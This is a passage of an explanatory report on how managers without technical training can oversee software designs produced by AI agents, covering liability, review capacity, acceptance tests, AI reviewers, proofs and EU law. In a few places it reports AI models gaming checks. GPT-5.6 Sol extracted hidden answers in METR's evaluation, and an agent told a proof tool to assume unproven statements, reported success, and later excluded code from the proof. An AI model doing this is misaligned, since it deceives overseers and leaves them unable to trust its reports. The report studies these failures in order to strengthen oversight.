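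If an AI agent cannot be liable, the law has to hold people or companies responsible. Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, which makes the person who appoints an agent liable for harm caused by "negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent." Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. This is a proposal and does not describe how courts already treat AI agents.

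Under such a rule, the company could be liable if it chose an agent with a known weakness in access control, or assigned a manager who could not recognise a leak to supervise the agent. It could no longer defend itself by blaming the agent. The rule would supplement any legal duty to appoint competent overseers and give the company a financial reason to pay for a review.

Such a rule would be hard to design well. If liability depended on how much control a company had over its agent, companies could reduce their liability by supervising less. The Restatement also limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. He suggests dividing responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For the portal, the developer could correct a mistake its model makes for thousands of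 customers, while the company could find out which branches' records a receptionist should see.

Even a good rule works only when somebody discovers the damage and traces it to its source. A customer who starts getting fraudulent phone calls may never learn that her number came from the portal.

### Full records and too much to read

Agents are easier to supervise than people in some ways. An engineer's notes usually leave out most of what he considered, whereas an agent can automatically record every file it opened and every test it ran. Kolt also notes that researchers can run experiments on agents that would be impossible with people. An evaluator could have an agent design the same portal 50 times, varying one sentence of the request, and compare the access rules. A human engineer would remember the earlier attempts and probably refuse to continue.

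These records mainly help people who can interpret them. The manager could read that the agent tested sign-in with three accounts and not know that it should also have tried an unregistered name. Both Kolt and Tomašev et al. point out that an agent's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its decision.

Agents also produce more work than people can check. In research on organisations, span of control means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that companies need to establish the equivalent number for agents and set it lower for more critical work. Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week to review designs. If human designers produce 5 a week, the engineer can spend 6 hours on each. If agents produce 60, each gets half an hour, which may be enough to see that a design has a section on access rules but not to test that section.

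Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if somebody can verify the result. If a task is too complex to check, the person or system delegating it should keep splitting it until each part matches an available check, such as an automatic test. If the delegator lacks the expertise, a specialist or another trusted third party can check the result. Splitting works well for parts of the portal such as the confirmation email, but less well for security, because an attacker can exploit the way two parts connect even when each has passed its own test.

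Thorough checking can cancel out an agent's price advantage. If an agent's design costs $2,000 but needs a $12,000 review, and an engineer's design costs $9,000 and needs a $3,000 review, the engineer's design is $2,000 cheaper overall.

### Whether technical managers get better results

Organisations run by managers from outside the field can perform worse than those run by people from it, which suggests that outside managers have not always coped well with human specialists. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has compared the two kinds of organisation in several settings. Her *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011) examined the chief executives of top-ranked American hospitals in cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25 percent higher on average than those run by other managers.

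In *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), Goodall, Kahn and Oswald reported a similar pattern in American professional basketball, where coaches who had been outstanding players won more games. Artz, Goodall and Oswald analyzed survey data on employees in the United States and Britain in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017). Employees were more satisfied with their jobs when they considered their supervisor competent, for example because the supervisor could do the employee's job if necessary.

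This research does not prove that expertise caused the better results. The hospital study compared hospitals at one point in time, and the best hospitals may attract doctors who want to lead. In the workplace surveys, employees rated their supervisors' competence, and happier employees may give higher ratings. The surveys also measured job satisfaction rather than the quality of technical decisions. None of the studies looked at managers approving software written by people or by agents.

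The findings still weaken the objection that supervision from outside the field has always worked. It may have worked well enough for most purposes while causing losses that organisations rarely measured. However, expert managers may also do well for reasons that matter less with agents, such as hiring better staff or earning their staff's respect.

### Relying on an agent without understanding its work

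A stronger version of the objection is that the manager will never understand the design but doesn't need to. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to think that someone else has it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If each had accepted only what they could verify themselves, nobody would have known the result. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself.

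By this argument, the manager could reasonably approve a design she does not understand. If she knew that an agent produced secure designs 99.9 percent of the time, reading the access rules herself would add almost nothing, and overruling the agent on a hunch would usually make the portal worse. It would not matter whether the agent has reasons as a physicist does. People rely on thermometers, which have no reasons, because somebody has checked them against a known temperature.

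But her reliance is reasonable only if she has good grounds for believing the figure, and her own experience cannot provide them. Suppose she has approved ten designs and all ten were secure. Even if 26 percent of such designs were insecure, she would still see ten secure ones in a row about 5 percent of the time. She also knows only that she has not heard of a breach, which does not establish that all ten were secure.

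To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of an agent's designs are insecure, evaluators would need to check about 300 randomly chosen designs and find no failures. At $5,000 per review, that would cost $1.5 million. A large developer or a public body could afford this, but a company that wants one portal could not. The designs would also have to resemble the portal and be produced by the same version of the agent, from requests like the manager's. If evaluators wrote precise technical requests, their results might not apply to a manager who leaves out the rule about branches.

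The developer is well placed to run such tests because it has the agent, the records and the money, but it also profits from a good result. Independent evaluators have less reason to overstate the agent's performance, but they may have less access and can still struggle to interpret their results, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests.

Evaluators also need people who can tell a secure design from an insecure one, or who can write tests that can. In Hardwig's argument, the manager may rely on an evaluator, who may rely on a team of engineers, but somebody must have examined the evidence. If firms stop training such engineers, the manager's trust in the agent will become harder to justify, even if the agent improves.

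## Checks for a manager who cannot judge the design

A company that wants one booking portal can check the design it is about to use, even if it cannot afford to test hundreds of an agent's designs. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how someone without formal training in software engineering tried to do this. She ran a healthcare practice's software platform, which coding agents had built and she could not have built alone. It handled note-taking, scheduling, payroll, access control and backups.

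### An operator without software training

The operator developed her method by trial and error as things went wrong. Eventually each change went through these steps:

1. The operator described the feature she wanted. The agent proposed an approach, which she approved or revised before it wrote any code.
2. The agent made the change, which then had to pass the project's tests.
3. A separate agent, which had not seen the conversation with the first, reviewed the change.
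4. The change went to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator could try it herself.
5. The change reached the live platform only if she explicitly approved it.

File permissions and the structure of the system kept the coding agents from accessing the practice's live data, so this protection did not depend on an agent obeying an instruction.

The agent remembered nothing between sessions, so it started each one by rereading a rulebook and a list of unfinished work. When something failed, the operator had the agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and propose a lesson for the rulebook, which she could accept or reject. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

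She also checked whether a test could catch a failure. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had the failure recreated on purpose and confirmed that the test then failed. The portal's manager could do the same with the test for the rule that protects other customers' bookings. The manager would ask the agent to remove the rule from a copy of the portal that holds only invented customers, then open another customer's booking to confirm that the rule is gone. If the test still passes on that copy, it does not detect that the rule is missing, and she can find this out without reading any code.

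Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's accumulated checks with four references that nobody had consulted while building the checks: three public lists of common security weaknesses and the security rule in US health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of the 84 relevant items, or 82 percent. That is a good result for someone who could not have written the list, although the agents' models may have learned these public standards in training. The result doesn't show that the platform was secure, since a check can cover a topic and still miss a flaw.

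Several of the checks themselves failed. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks crash and 88 of the other 90 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98 percent, although only 88 percent of all the checks passed.

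In the most harmful failure, a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a breakdown and repeatedly tried to repair it automatically, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor had been limited to sending messages, the operator would have lost a few minutes.

Staging worked well for behaviour that the operator could see. The clearest failures involved things she could learn about only from other software, such as whether a backup was usable. She needed to know whether each check had run, what it had examined, and what it could do if it was wrong. A manager can ask those questions without technical training, and can sometimes test the result directly instead of relying on a report. For example, the operator could have someone restore last night's backup to an empty machine, and then look for a few bookings she knows.

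This is a single case, based on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records. She had helped create both the platform and its checks, so her account may be too favourable, although the researchers compared it with the records where they could. They had no similar platform for comparison, so they could not show that her method reduced the number of defects. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same things it did.

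### What each remedy leaves to the manager

The portal's manager has five main kinds of check available. They differ in how much she still has to know to rely on them.

| Remedy | What the manager still has to know |
|---|---|
| Acceptance tests with numbers | How people will use the portal, what they must never be able to do, and whether the tests cover everything important |
| Expert review of decisions that are hard to reverse | Which decisions those are, and who is qualified to review them |
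| Reviewing agents | How much a favourable review is worth, and what to do when agents disagree |
| Scanners and machine-checked proofs | Which rules the tool checked, and whether the company needs other rules |
| Written decision records | The business reason for each decision, and whether it still holds |

### Acceptance tests with numbers

An acceptance test is a condition that software must meet before the buyer accepts it. The manager can check whether a portal passed a test with a numerical threshold, even though she cannot check whether it "scales well".

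| Hidden quality | Possible acceptance test for the portal |
|---|---|
| Scalability | With 10,000 people using the portal at once, 95 percent of pages load within 2 seconds |
| Security | A program signed in as one customer requests 1,000 other customers' bookings and receives none |
| Maintainability | An engineer who did not build the portal adds a second branch within two days, and all earlier tests still pass |

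The numbers need careful wording. If 10,000 people have accounts, the portal has to answer 500 requests a second when all of them open a page every 20 seconds, but only 5 when one in a hundred is online. An agent that tested only the easier case could honestly report that the portal supports 10,000 users. An average can also hide slow pages. If 95 percent of pages load in half a second and the rest take 10.5 seconds, the average is still only one second.

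*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using agents to write security software at a German company. One requirement was that a program's running time should reveal nothing about the secret data it handles. The sign-in function that answered faster for some accounts lacked this property. Philipp turned the requirement into an automatic pass-or-fail test, and concluded that an agent can be trusted to achieve only what it gets feedback on. This is one specialist's experience, but it suggests that a numerical test can improve the agent's work as well as help the manager judge it.

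The agent must not be able to weaken the tests. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of solving the task, so the manager's company should keep the acceptance tests where the agent can't read or change them. An engineer should also help write the tests. The manager knows how many customers will book in December, but she may not think to test what happens when two of them swap appointments at the same moment.

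### Expert review of decisions that are hard to reverse

An engineer who cannot study every part of the design can concentrate on the parts that would be hard to change later. For the portal, these include how it stores bookings, how customers sign in and where it enforces the access rules. The company can correct the colour of a button or the wording of an email in minutes.

Software architects seem to set priorities in a similar way. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers. The group agreed that people should supervise more critical decisions more closely, and one participant defined criticality as a combination of uncertainty and the cost of change. Participants were willing to accept some things they did not fully understand if they could estimate how far the damage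 would spread.

A design can therefore reduce how much expert review it needs. If only one part of the portal can read phone numbers, an engineer can examine that part closely and review the rest less closely, but if all twelve booking pages can read them, she has to examine all twelve closely.

The manager may not know which decisions are hard to reverse. She can ask the agent to list its main decisions and estimate what each would cost to change after a year of use, then pay an engineer for an hour to correct the list. The engineer is likely to add decisions that the agent made but didn't mention. The manager can then use the earlier calculation of what a review is worth to help decide how many of these decisions to have reviewed.

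The discussion recorded opinions and did not test whether this approach prevents failures. The participants came from one conference with a particular interest in software design, and only one of the 18 who returned a questionnaire rated themselves an expert in architecture.

Experts can also disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers classified the same 60 comments on code, for example as identifying a known fault or making another useful suggestion. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Judging a design is a broader task, so a company should expect some disagreement about the portal too.

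### Reviewing agents

A second agent can look for faults in a design or a piece of code. This is more promising than asking the first agent to check its own work, as the novices did, because the second agent starts without the first one's reasoning and the manager can tell it to find problems.

Reviewing agents still miss many faults. Pereira and colleagues gave nine AI reviewing systems 174 real changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a fault that somebody later fixed. The best two systems found about a third of these faults, and 46 and 49 percent of the severe ones.

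Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1 percent of the known faults, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. A manager who reads twenty sensible comments could easily conclude that the reviewer was thorough. The researchers recommend using such agents to assist human reviewers, not to decide alone whether a change goes ahead. The test used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and other AI models judged most of the comments.

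Newer models have the same weakness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, and no combination of model and effort did better.

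Across all the models and settings, the reviewers also rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9 percent. Most of these objections concerned behaviour that the project's official repair shares, so at least some of it was real, but the project's developers had accepted it.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes that pass the ordinary tests, and 167 of them are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues give for Django. A reviewer that accepts 45 percent of wrong changes and rejects 9 percent of correct ones would let 75 wrong changes through. The share of wrong changes among those accepted would fall from 16.7 to about 9 percent. That reduction is good value at roughly 9 cents per review with Opus. But about 75 of the reviewer's roughly 167 objections would be mistaken, and the manager could not tell which.

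These miss rates may be somewhat too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks. Without those cases, the study no longer supports the conclusion that more effort makes the reviewer accept fewer wrong changes. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers as a gate, which makes the unfavourable result more credible.

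### Scanners and machine-checked proofs

Scanners such as Semgrep are fast and apply the same rules every time, but they can't detect that the portal lacks a rule about branches unless someone has configured them to check for one.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared a scanner with other sources of security feedback. The same model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote programs and revised them over several rounds with feedback from one of four sources. The researchers compared the improvement each source reported with the improvement on independent tests of whether the programs both worked and were secure.

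| Source of feedback | Improvement it reported, in percentage points | Improvement on independent tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the running program, with a separate judgement of the results | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL, a scanner | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| An AI model reading the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Tests for which an AI model also chose the expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

When an AI model read the code, the reported security improved, but the programs got no better by the independent measure. The scanner helped a little. Running attacks helped much more, probably because judging what a program did is easier than working out from its code what it might do. GPT-5.2 was right 88 percent of the time when it judged records of what programs had done, compared with 61 percent when it judged the code.

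Le and colleagues developed the attack system themselves, and its benefit was smaller in larger projects, where it raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed securely from about 20 percent to 25 percent. The system also discarded about 11 percent of its attacks because they could have given misleading evidence, for example by performing the forbidden action themselves. Still, the manager can understand the result of an attack, such as the program opening a stranger's booking, even if she can't interpret a warning about an access-control function.

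A machine-checked mathematical proof offers a stronger guarantee because it shows that code meets a written specification for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. In Philipp's project, a tool proved 49,280 statements about software written mostly by the agents. The work on one component took about six hours of human supervision, while a similar component took a junior specialist about six weeks.

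The software still contained defects. In one program for secure connections, the agent had swapped two of the values that go into the encryption keys. All the proofs succeeded because nobody had specified the order of those values. When Philipp tried the program with an independent one, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Similarly, a tool could prove that the portal follows its access rules even if those rules let every receptionist read every branch's bookings.

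An agent may also bypass the proof. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, it told the tool to assume they were true and then reported success. After he prohibited this, an agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. A human reviewer noticed the false assumptions, but a manager who saw only the final report would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Written decision records

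A decision record is a short note that explains what somebody decided, why, and what they rejected. One for the portal might look like this:

> Receptionists can see bookings only at their own branch, because they have no reason to see the phone numbers of customers elsewhere. We rejected a shared list for all branches. We should review this if receptionists start covering for one another across branches.

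The code may show that the portal has this restriction, but not why. Without the record, an agent later asked to "make it easier for branches to help each other" might remove it, not knowing that it protected customers. A record also helps an engineer review the design, since she can read twenty decisions in an hour and choose the doubtful ones to investigate.

Participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion often used AI to write these records but wanted people to supply the judgement behind the decisions. One participant's company lets only people edit the document that sets its technical rules. The records also help agents, which may not otherwise retain earlier decisions between sessions.

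A record becomes harmful if people follow it after it has gone out of date. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, about half of which had a file of background information and instructions for agents. In the median file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those locations were wrong, depending on the counting method. A wrong location suggests that nobody has kept the file up to date, though it does not prove that an instruction is wrong.

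Small error rates add up when a change depends on several records. If each record independently has a 5 percent chance of being outdated, a change that relies on five records has about a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of relying on at least one outdated record. Gholinejad proposes checking records automatically at the start of each session, but reports no measurements of whether this helps.

Gholinejad describes a study by Gloaguen and others in which such documentation files generally did not help agents complete more tasks but raised costs by about a fifth. The agents followed specific instructions in the files, so a short list of decisions like the one about branches may be more useful than a long description of the system.

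The manager can write the business reasons herself and notice when they change. But she can't tell whether a technical reason is sound, and an agent can write a convincing reason for a bad decision.

### What European law requires

All five remedies depend on someone who knows the field to write the tests, review the critical decisions or specify what a tool should prove. The EU's AI Act requires competent people to oversee some AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) analyses how the Act applies to agents.

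Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to appoint competent overseers, the duty mentioned earlier.

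Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between these duties. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the user, but the Act does not clearly oblige the user to implement the measures the provider specifies. They also doubt Article 14's assumptions that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that they can always reverse what it has done.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

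Most software design decisions will fall outside the rules even then. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that designs a booking portal normally fits neither description. The classification depends on what the AI system is for, not on whether the person approving its work can judge that work. The Act's oversight duties could therefore not apply to a design that exposes thousands of customers' phone numbers, although data protection law still would.

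There are exceptions. If a company asked an agent to build an AI system that marks students' exams, the finished system could be high-risk, in which case its provider would have to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose AI system also counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer is not enough if other documents indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An agent that mostly designs ordinary software could therefore come under the rules because of its other possible uses.

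### Who signs off

The company can require a competent overseer where the law does not. It could, for example, require a senior engineer's signature before anyone builds a design that handles personal data, takes payments or would cost more than $10,000 to reverse. The manager can recognise the first two conditions herself. For the third, she needs an estimate from someone other than the agent that wrote the design.

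The manager would still decide the price and delivery date, but she could not overrule the engineer on security to meet a deadline. If she could, the signature would change nothing. The company also shouldn't reward the engineer for approving designs quickly, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI output without examining it.

If the rule covers too much, approval fatigue can turn the signature into a formality. Van Heesch and colleagues call this "fly-by approval" and compare it to dismissing cookie notices. In the earlier example, an engineer had half an hour for each of 60 designs. If the rule covers only the 6 that are hardest to reverse, she has five hours for each.

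Several people can share oversight, so one engineer does not need to know everything. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing it among people who check individual results, people who look for patterns over time and people who check compliance with the law. For the portal, the manager could try out each new feature, an engineer could review the access rules and investigate repeated failures, and a data protection officer could decide which records staff may see.

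When work is divided, each person may assume somebody else has done it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they wrote down each person's duties and found that responsibility could get lost between two official overseers. The portal's manager might assume that the engineer had checked the rule about branches, while the engineer assumed that the manager had decided every receptionist needed access. The company should therefore name the person responsible for each hidden quality and each acceptance test.

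A small company without a senior engineer can hire one for a few hours or buy a service whose engineers have already set sensible limits. A participant in the architecture discussion argued that when people without training build software on such a service, whoever designed the controls around the AI model has in effect designed the architecture. A company that buys the service is relying on the supplier's competence, so it still needs independent evidence that the controls work.

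None of these sources tested whether sign-off rules reduce failures. The case for such rules rests on evidence that reviewers who know the field catch more defects and need time to do so.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

A senior engineer's sign-off is a weaker check if she has spent three years only approving agents' work. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to invest deliberately in training overseers and maintaining their skills. A participant in the architecture discussion compared this with aviation, saying that authorities require pilots to fly for a certain amount of time without the autopilot.

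A company could similarly require each reviewer to design one small system a year without an agent, or to solve a critical problem herself before reading the agent's solution. Some participants already avoided AI for certain tasks because they feared losing their skills, while others saw no reason to do work that an agent could do. The group partly agreed that programming skills are at greater risk than the ability to make architectural decisions, but nobody measured either.

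Reviewers also need work that holds their attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the system was weak or deciding borderline cases. An engineer who reviews a few difficult decisions may therefore stay more engaged than one who reads everything the agent produces, though the workshops did not follow anyone over time.

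The company can test its reviewers much as the healthcare operator checked her tests, by adding designs with known flaws to the review queue and making sure nobody builds them. This gives reviewers practice and shows whether they are losing their skills, but a precise answer requires many designs. If an engineer catches 14 of 20 planted flaws, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. A small company would therefore have to combine results from several reviewers or years to detect a moderate decline.
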